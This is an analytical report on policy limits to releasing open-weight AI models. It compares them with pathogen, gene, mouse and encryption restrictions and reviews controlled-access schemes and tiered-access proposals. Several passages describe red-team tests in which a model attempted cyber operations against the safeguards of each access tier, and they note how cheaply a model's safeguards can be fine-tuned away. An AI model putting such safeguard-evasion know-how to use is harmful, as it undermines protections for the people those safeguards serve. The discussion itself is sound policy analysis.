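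Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A source told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Such a delay would result from a limit on computing power, not a condition on release, and would affect users of open weights far more than a registration form that takes a few days.

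Even the American rule requires licences rather than imposing a ban, and some data centres that already provide the restricted services have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Companies may already be changing their plans. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use advanced NVIDIA chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the rule influenced the decision.

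Investors seem to have worried about the Chinese draft. On October 23, after state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% and Z.ai's by more than 8%, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Z.ai wasn't named, so investors may have taken the news as a sign that the rules would be mild for everyone. But both companies' shares had been falling for months, and a one-day rise can have many causes.

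### Have European rules driven open models away?

Developers kept releasing capable open models after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss that month, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and NVIDIA published much larger models in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

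These releases show that the duties didn't stop publication, but not what compliance cost. Some developers may have complied cheaply, while others may have ignored the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite fines under the AI Act of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but those are for prohibited uses of AI. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Commission starts imposing such fines, developers that have ignored the duties will have to comply, pay or withdraw.

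Some developers have excluded Europeans through their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the models that process images. They could still use products that others built with those models. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, which affected training on European users' data, rather than the AI Act.

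Meta's choice of models supports that explanation, because a company trying to avoid the Act's safety duties would have withheld its large text model first. Europeans could still download that model, the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta had trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The models Meta withheld included one with only 11 billion parameters.

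Tencent has also excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for some of its Hunyuan models. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't explain every exclusion. All three have strict data protection laws, which is a plausible common reason, though other laws may have contributed. The exclusions hurt European researchers and firms, but they are weak evidence about the effect of security rules.

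China has imposed conditions before release for longer. Developers must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed this process by the end of 2025, and Chinese open-weight releases grew quickly during that period. The requirement clearly didn't prevent a large open-weight industry from developing. But the count leaves out any models that developers abandoned or delayed because of the requirement, and the assessment covers public services rather than downloads themselves.

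In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) pointed out in August that observers had expected a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the open releases had continued. But he thought Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness against security.

### Telling a chilling effect from a business decision

Comparing developers that face a rule with similar ones that don't would help separate fear of the rule from commercial strategy, which a simple count of open releases can't do. Suppose a rule applied only to Chinese developers, who openly released eight of ten flagship models in the year before it and five of ten in the year after, while developers elsewhere went from four of ten to three. The Chinese share would have fallen by 30 percentage points and the other by 10, leaving 20 points that the rule might explain. But 20 points would be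 only two models, which a change of strategy at one company could account for.

The American computing limits make the comparison less reliable because they affect the same Chinese developers at nearly the same time. So few models exceed the relevant thresholds that there may never be enough data for a clear statistical answer.

If developers are avoiding China's threshold, new Chinese models should cluster just below two trillion parameters, with no similar cluster among models from other countries. The first large models after the draft had 2.4 and 2.8 trillion parameters, but their developers had almost certainly fixed those sizes before October 16. This test will therefore become useful only for models designed in 2027.

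Whether Alibaba releases the Qwen4-Max weights once a newer model replaces it could provide some evidence of why it kept them private. If it was protecting sales, it would have less reason to withhold them by then, but if it feared the size threshold, that reason would remain because the model would still have 2.4 trillion parameters.

The most useful records are unpublished. The Chinese commerce ministry knows how many developers have registered open releases, how long each one waited and how many withdrew. Developers know what they planned to publish before the draft appeared, and whether their lawyers or sales departments objected. The ministry's waiting times would show whether registration is as quick for an unknown developer as it was for DeepSeek. To count the models that never appeared, researchers would need developers' release plans from before the rule.

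## What did comparable restrictions do to research in other fields?

Some older fields have the before-and-after comparisons that AI lacks. Researchers have measured how American security rules affected work on dangerous pathogens, and how private restrictions affected work on laboratory mice and human genes. The American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s are better known, but their effect on research is much less well measured.

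### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, posed as a laboratory and ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. No law prohibited him from having them, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress responded by requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, two further laws extended the controls to possession of listed pathogens. Laboratories that held them had to register, secure their stocks and submit staff for background checks. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval by the end of 2012.

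Under these laws, approved scientists could continue their research, but the work became slower and more expensive. That makes the laws the closest parallel to conditions on releasing model weights.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that commonly causes hospital infections and that the laws don't cover. More scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, but each paper cost far more. The table uses the study's averages as Morse reports them.

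| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the laws don't explain all of the increase. Dividing the other two figures by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

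The laws probably don't explain all of that either. Morse notes that the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research scientists did, or for the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government funder, also increased its biodefence spending from $42 million in 2001 to $187 million in 2002 (NIAID, 2005). Research takes years to publish, so a jump in funding lowers the number of papers per dollar for a while even without a new rule.

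The extra money also hid the loss from anyone who only counted papers. If funding for anthrax research had risen tenfold while output fell from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, the number of papers would still have grown by about 76%. Growth in the use of open-weight models could similarly hide the losses a rule causes.

### What slowed the work down

The scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed all complained about paperwork, and some said their projects took twice as long. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that they had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, said she waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its most secure laboratory. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Some of that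 delay came from the Army's own rules, which were stricter than the law.

Research money also went to guards, cameras and walls. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that when the government published its rules, it expected them to cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. At the earlier average of about $59,000 per anthrax paper, the upper figure would have paid for 12 papers. Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades.

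Several predicted harms didn't happen. American scientists didn't leave en masse, and research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). New scientists entered the field, although more of them later left than did newcomers to *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests some of those who left were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

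The effect on collaboration was mixed. More organisations worked together after 2002, and joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common in Ebola research. Dias and colleagues found a decline only in anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria. This is odd, because that work should have been easier to do under the new rules. Perhaps foreign partners avoided anything connected with anthrax, but the decline may have had another cause. Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, told Grant that the laws had inhibited international collaboration, but the Ebola results don't support so broad a claim.

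Counting papers per dollar also leaves out some losses, such as destroyed research samples. One scientist studying Valley fever, a fungal disease, relied on patient samples from other laboratories. *Select agent security clearance stymies research*, in The Scientist, reported that those laboratories began destroying the samples under the new rules instead of sending them to him. The government later removed the fungus from the select agent list, but the destroyed samples could not be recovered.

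At first the same rules applied to every listed pathogen. Scientists complained that this made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult, and in 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the pathogens that posed the greatest risk. A panel chose 13 for stricter controls.

### Did the pathogen rules improve security?

Laboratories reported no thefts of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010. The government confirmed the loss of one of the more than 3,400 shipments they sent in those years, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. Morse, who helped design the original rules as an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, still considers their effect on terrorism hard to determine. Thefts may have been just as rare before the rules, and nobody can count the people who gave up because a pathogen was too hard to get.

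People can also get around the controls in two obvious ways. Someone with microbiological training can collect many of the listed pathogens from nature, though not smallpox, which no longer circulates. An approved scientist could misuse a laboratory's stock. Investigators believed the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 came from a federal laboratory, so the government later added checks on staff who handle the 13 most dangerous pathogens.

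In one survey, 93.4% of the affected scientists still agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, so their complaints about paperwork weren't simply opposition to any control.

### Easier access to laboratory mice

The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice and had placed conditions on their use. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated easier access to them for academics. The agreements didn't cover other engineered mice, so economists could use those as a comparison group.

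*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each kind of mouse to the paper that first described it, then compared how follow-on research changed for mice that the agreements covered and mice that they didn't. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010), which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others.

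The agreements also changed who did the research and what they studied. Murray and colleagues found that new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of topics. Before them, established laboratories could presumably negotiate with DuPont or already had the mice, while a newcomer with an unusual idea had less reason to seek access. If conditions on model weights work similarly, the first projects to disappear would be speculative ones by people outside the main laboratories, and the number of papers might hardly change.

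Scientists created as many new engineered mice after the agreements as before. This is some evidence that openness doesn't discourage people from making research tools, but academics made many of these mice and benefited when others cited their work. The finding may not apply to AI companies, which have to recover their costs.

### Two years of private control over human genes

The gene study is the most carefully designed of the three. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome while the publicly funded Human Genome Project was still working on its own. About 1,700 genes, or 6% of the total, appeared in Celera's draft before the public project had sequenced them. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. But users couldn't redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The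 restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene, compared with 2.1 per non-Celera gene sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. However, the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, so Celera's were probably already less interesting. After adjusting for the number of earlier papers on each gene, Williams estimated that the restriction reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

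Williams then compared Celera genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict which group it fell into. The second group was therefore restricted for an extra year more or less by chance. Once both groups were public, scientists published papers on them at similar rates. But they had found links to diseases or other traits for fewer genes in the second group, and the gap remained several years later. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

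This is direct evidence that a short, predictable restriction can have lasting effects even when academics can use the material for free. Some may have avoided the genes because they hoped to develop a product later or expected Celera to win patents. Williams attributes the loss to the difficulty of negotiating licences, but the data don't separate academic from commercial research.

The comparison between genes can also exaggerate the total loss. Suppose scientists would have published 100 papers on restricted genes and 100 on unrestricted ones, but the restriction makes them switch 20 papers from the first group to the second. The restricted genes then have 80 papers and the unrestricted ones 120, which looks like a shortfall of a third even though the total is still 200. The mouse study has the same problem. But someone looking for the cause of a particular disease can't simply switch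 to another gene, so the total loss is unlikely to be zero.

Neither study evaluates whether the restrictions were worthwhile overall. Williams notes that the prospect of selling data may have encouraged Celera to start sequencing the genome, which could have made the whole genome available sooner. DuPont and Celera restricted access to protect revenue, so the studies also can't show whether a security restriction is justified.

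### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department the source code for an encryption method called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He wanted to discuss the method with other scientists. Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* reports that officials told him he would need a licence to publish it in any form, even on paper.

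Bernstein sued, arguing that the Constitution protected source code as speech. A district court agreed in 1997, but its order didn't take effect while the government appealed. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him and called the rules a "prepublication licensing scheme". It then withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government loosened its controls on open-source encryption software, and the case ended in 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

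More than seven years passed between Bernstein's first submission and the looser rules. A new encryption method can still be useful after such a wait, but an AI model would be obsolete. His legal argument might also be weaker for model weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

One lawsuit can't show how many cryptographers abandoned a project, moved abroad or ignored the rules. Unlike with the pathogen laws, no well-known study compares researchers' output before and after the encryption controls.

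The harm to ordinary users is easier to see. Weak encryption was easier to export than strong encryption, so companies made "export-grade" versions for foreign customers. Many of these used 40-bit keys, which have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test them all in about 18 minutes. Testing all possible values of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use would take the same computer about 10^22 years.

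Exporters also limited the public keys that two computers use to set up a secure connection, typically to 512 bits. Many websites still accepted these weak keys long after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015 security researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone intercepting a connection could trick a browser and a website into using a 512-bit key and then break that key. The attacks worked on Americans too, though the government had only wanted to weaken encryption abroad.

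A developer who removes computer security skills from an open-weight model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also releasing a weakened version. But an organisation that finds the model inadequate can replace it without anyone's permission. Export-grade keys lasted because websites wanted to stay compatible with old software, and most models don't create that kind of dependence.

### How well the cases fit model weights

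| Case | Cost of copying | Substitutes | Possible harm from open access | Was the security benefit measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | High: laboratories must grow, store and ship live samples | Poor for scientists who study a particular disease | Mass casualties for the worst agents | No |
| Mice | Moderate: laboratories must breed and ship animals | Other mice for some experiments | Little | Not a security rule |
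| Celera's genes | Almost none, but the contract forbade sharing | The public sequence, within two years | Little | Not a security rule |
| Encryption | Almost none | Software written abroad | Criminals and foreign governments could hide their messages | No public measurement; much of the evidence would be secret |
| Model weights | Almost none, though large models are expensive to run | Good for many small firms, poor for safety evaluators | Disputed, and greater for more capable models | Not yet |

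Encryption software is the closest comparison for how easily model weights spread. By 1997 US export rules exempted printed books, so volunteers abroad legally obtained the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, on paper and scanned it into a computer. Published model weights are just as hard to contain, but outsiders have no copy of the weights before they are published.

The pathogen laws are the closest match in motive, since fear of biological weapons is also a reason for limiting AI models. But they apply to every laboratory that holds a listed pathogen, which has to register, pay for security and vet its staff for as long as it keeps the samples. A testing or registration rule for open weights applies to the developer, usually once, and a university that downloads the published model has no paperwork to do. The two- to five-fold rise in the cost of pathogen research is therefore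 a poor estimate of what such a rule would cost users. The figure would be more relevant if governments made everyone who held the weights register and guard them.

Celera's restriction resembles letting academics use a model on the developer's terms but not share it. Its effects were probably larger than those a short delay would have on people who are content with last year's open-weight model. They may be closer to the effects on researchers who need a particular model, as safety evaluators often do. Even then, a rule's security benefit could outweigh the lost research. A 25% reduction in research is hard to defend if it only protects a company's sales, but a government might accept it to prevent an epidemic.

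A regulator could also copy Williams's method. Suppose it had to review 40 similar models and chose 20 by lottery to review first, so that half waited one month and the rest waited four months. Researchers could count the papers and modified versions based on each group over the next few years and see whether the models that waited longer caught up.

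## Can controlled access replace open weights for legitimate users?

Under controlled access, a developer or public body lets selected or verified users work with a capable model, while everyone else waits or does without. This would give AI researchers terms similar to those Celera offered academics. How well it replaces open weights depends on who gets access and what they can do with the model.

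### Five alternatives to immediate publication

A research API lets users fine-tune a model or examine its internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built for open-weight models suggests that such an API is technically feasible. Users also avoid buying hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that the GPUs needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at lower precision.

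A developer can also send the weights to researchers who prove their identity, state a purpose and sign an agreement. These researchers can then do almost anything an open-weight user can, except share the model or their own versions of it.

In a secure facility, researchers send their code to the machines that hold the weights, and the operator checks what comes out. Limiting the amount of data that leaves makes large models slow to steal. If the facility let each user remove one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than four years to copy the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3. But the same limit would restrict research on model internals, which also produces large files. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, the data for a 500-token page fills about two gigabytes. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis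 inside the facility, with whatever software the operator allowed.

The other two alternatives concern timing. A developer can give selected defenders early access, as in Commey's defender-first window, or publish the weights for everyone after a delay. Of the five alternatives, only delayed publication eventually gives ordinary users everything an open release would.

### GPT-2 and the first Llama

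OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce misleading text. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI.

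In August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Their model had been public for more than two months by then, so OpenAI's delay probably wasn't what had prevented misuse.

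GPT-2's nine-month staged release did little lasting damage to research, since people were still making discoveries with the model years later. But a staged release of one model doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next model's weights. OpenAI released no more open-weight language models until August 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

When Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, it instead approved researchers case by case and sent them the weights under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't recover them all, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. After the leak, the licence stopped only companies that respected it from using the model in their products. In July Meta published Llama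 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

A scheme that hands out weights becomes less secure as it admits more people. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

With 1,000 recipients it is about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that sends out weights would want to keep the group small. A secure facility can admit more people because none of them takes a copy away.

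### Who got access in 2026

The best-documented recent schemes are for computer security. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in the expanded programme are about one in a thousand of those who need access.

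Anthropic had a sensible reason for its choices. It estimated that for most of the partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. People who use the partners' software benefit from the repairs without having access themselves. But nobody has measured how many of these flaws the partners would have found with an open-weight model.

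The countries in the expansion were mostly wealthy American allies. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a partial list of 14, including Canada, Germany, India and South Korea. None of those 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

Organisations that are granted access can also easily lose it. After the US export order of June 12, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*), but others had to wait longer.

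In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and set up three tiers. It tested the safeguards by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each.

| Tier | Who can apply | Expected wait | Attempts that safeguards stopped | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Any customer | None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, software maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 46 of 50 | 4 |
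| Red Team Access | Company and government teams, testing firms | A few weeks | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported |

The 46 stopped attempts suggest that a defender who needs to simulate a whole attack must qualify for Red Team Access, which individual researchers currently can't do. They don't mean that safeguards would block 92% of a defender's ordinary work, because the test consists of attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to allow.

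Defense Access covers incident investigation and malware analysis, the work that closed models refused to do for Hugging Face in July. A team approved in advance might now avoid those refusals. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days, so a team that applied on the first day of an attack might not get an answer until it was over. Help Net Security reports that the programme requires data retention so that Anthropic can watch for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control.

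OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Its Blue level is for defensive work, and its Red level also covers authorised attacks. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for Blue and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. It doesn't promise to approve applicants who meet these requirements. In November 2026, Blue users had the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and only Red users got fewer refusals. A small security firm can't build Daybreak into a product for its customers, though it can apply to a separate partner programme.

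Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has rejected, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or find out whether small organisations are rejected more often than large ones.

### Which needs remain unmet

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each scheme works, since there is little evidence from similar users under different schemes.

| Form of access | Researchers | Small developers | Safety evaluators | Defenders |
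|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Fair: suits planned experiments better than new methods | Fair: cheap to start, but no private copy | Fair: depends on filters and permitted training | Fair: safeguards may block urgent work |
| Weights for verified researchers | Good, but they can't share modified models | Poor: commercial users may not qualify | Good for those admitted | Fair: needs approval and hardware beforehand |
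| Secure facility | Good for internals, but slower | Poor: can't run a product there | Good for deep tests | Poor: slow in an emergency |
| Early access for defenders | Poor | Poor | Poor unless the scheme admits them | Good for those chosen |
| Publication after a delay | Good after the wait | Good after the wait | Poor before release, good afterwards | Fair: depends on the length of the wait |

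Privacy is hard to provide when someone else holds the weights. A hospital can sign a contract that forbids the provider from reading its records, but it has to trust the provider to comply. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of running a model on one's own machines.

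A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner, might narrow that difference. A developer could use one to put a model on a hospital's computer without revealing the weights or seeing the hospital's records. But Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most of these environments run on ordinary processors and have limited resources. Gomes cites a study of DeepSeek models in which GPUs were about 12 times faster on average than ordinary processors. The method is practical for small models today, but governments most want to restrict large ones.

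Permanent access would be easier to arrange. A secure facility could promise to keep every version of a model for ten years, which would let researchers repeat old experiments without holding the weights. Commercial schemes don't offer this. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than a year after it released GPT-5.5.

The freedom to modify a model includes the freedom to publish the result, and controlled access falls furthest short on publication. The developers of Greece's Krikri need to give their finished model to anyone who wants it. A scheme that allowed this would also release most of the original model, because a fine-tuned model contains nearly everything the original learned. Such projects have to use a different model until the original model's developer publishes its weights.

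Controlled access can be a better option financially than a download for a university that could never afford the GPUs to run the model, but someone still has to pay for the machines and for staff to check applications. Application delays also matter more for short projects. A six-week wait would use up half of a student's twelve-week project but hardly affect a three-year one.

### Three proposals for wider access

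The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants openness to depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Under the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), most models could remain open. Those that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go to verified researchers or into secure test environments. Models that couldn't be released safely in any form would stay closed.

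Özcan and colleagues model verification on restricted medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet applicants and require them to protect the data. They want government safety institutes to develop the thresholds but don't propose numbers. Developers would pay to build and run the access systems, which gives them a reason to skip the middle tier, since keeping a model closed costs less than vetting researchers who bring in little revenue. A rule could require developers to offer research access, or a public fund could pay for it.

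*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Models for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Controls on models for research and business would tighten with capability, though some of these models could still have open weights. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could download them.

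An independent body would score each model from 1 to 3 on four measures: capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_safety)

A weak model can therefore end up in the top tier. If a developer offered a small model for controlling a power grid, it would score 3 for its field. The grid's operators then couldn't download it and run it offline, even though that might be the safest way to use it.

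The lower tiers might also be less open than they appear. Under the proposal, a model whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Since current defences against tampering largely fail, this rule could affect many of the open-weight models that researchers and small firms use now. Autonomy is also hard to score, because a user can connect a downloaded model to software that lets it act for hours without supervision.

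Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway. They expect the tiers to make leading models spread less often and at a higher price. They don't say who would pay the independent bodies.

Gomes would control the chips and let weights circulate more freely. New AI chips would produce signed records of what they had run, a process called attestation. The proposal begins with three rules:

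- Chips record every training run above a set amount of computation.
- The most capable models run only on approved chips, which prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips report to an authority at regular intervals and lose some functions if they don't.

The first rule would miss the removal of a model's safeguards, although Gomes criticises European rules for overlooking such small changes. Suppose someone trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual approximation, that takes:

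6 × (70 × 10^9) × 100,000 ≈ 4 × 10^16 FLOP

A GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish the run in under two minutes. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also record almost all ordinary fine-tuning, including the much larger chemistry project behind LlaSMol.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If the strongest models could run only on approved chips that blocked copying, a laboratory couldn't download and share them as it can today. Older chips would also keep working for years without controls. Gomes argues that the uncontrolled share of the world's computing power would shrink as new chips spread. That would help against people training large models, but someone could still misuse a small model on a single old machine.

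| Proposal | Weights that stay open | Who verifies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Models that meet safety standards | Safety institutes set tests; developers check users | Developers, for the access systems |
| Toh and Jain | Learning models and some research models | Independent national bodies and an international standards body | Not specified |
| Gomes | Most models, with copying limits on the strongest | Chips, overseen by regional and international authorities | Development banks, governments or dedicated funds, for pilot projects |

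All three proposals depend on institutions that don't yet exist in the required form. The Özcan proposal requires the least institution-building, because a developer and a safety institute could try it with one model. Gomes's proposal requires chip makers and rival governments to cooperate.

### Who should decide who gets in?

Safety evaluators already depend on developers for access, and controlled access would put other researchers and potential competitors in the same position. A developer could cite security when rejecting a critic or a promising rival, and the applicant might never learn the real reason. AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone depends on a few companies for capable AI.

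OpenAI's selection of four outside evaluators in November 2026 shows how much influence a developer keeps after giving outsiders access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, one of the four, to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. By early December, Apollo's head of research had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief said this misrepresented the access on offer and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request OpenAI had refused. Apollo's willingness to complain is a good sign, but outsiders can't tell who is right.

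Supporters of controlled access can reply that a public body, rather than the developer, could decide who gets access. An article in Just Security proposes giving vetted researchers every component of higher-risk models, with oversight by government or industry bodies to limit conflicts of interest. A public body has no product to protect, and a law could require it to publish its criteria, meet deadlines, explain refusals in writing and hear appeals. It would also need the legal power to make developers provide access, because otherwise a company could still withhold the model from approved researchers.

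Governments have their own reasons to exclude people, however. ENISA lost its access because of an American order, and Anthropic reviews applicants for its Specialized tier together with the US government. A national body might treat a foreign university as a security risk or be slow to admit researchers who criticise official policy. An international body would reduce that problem but would probably take years to set up. Reserving some places for a lottery among all applicants who passed a basic security check would partly help, because officials couldn't fill every place with people they preferred.

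Fair admission to controlled access would help researchers and evaluators most, because they can finish their work inside a scheme and publish the findings. It would help developers who pass models on to others much less. For example, a school can use a Greek language model on its own computers without applying to anyone, but only if the model's developers are allowed to share it.
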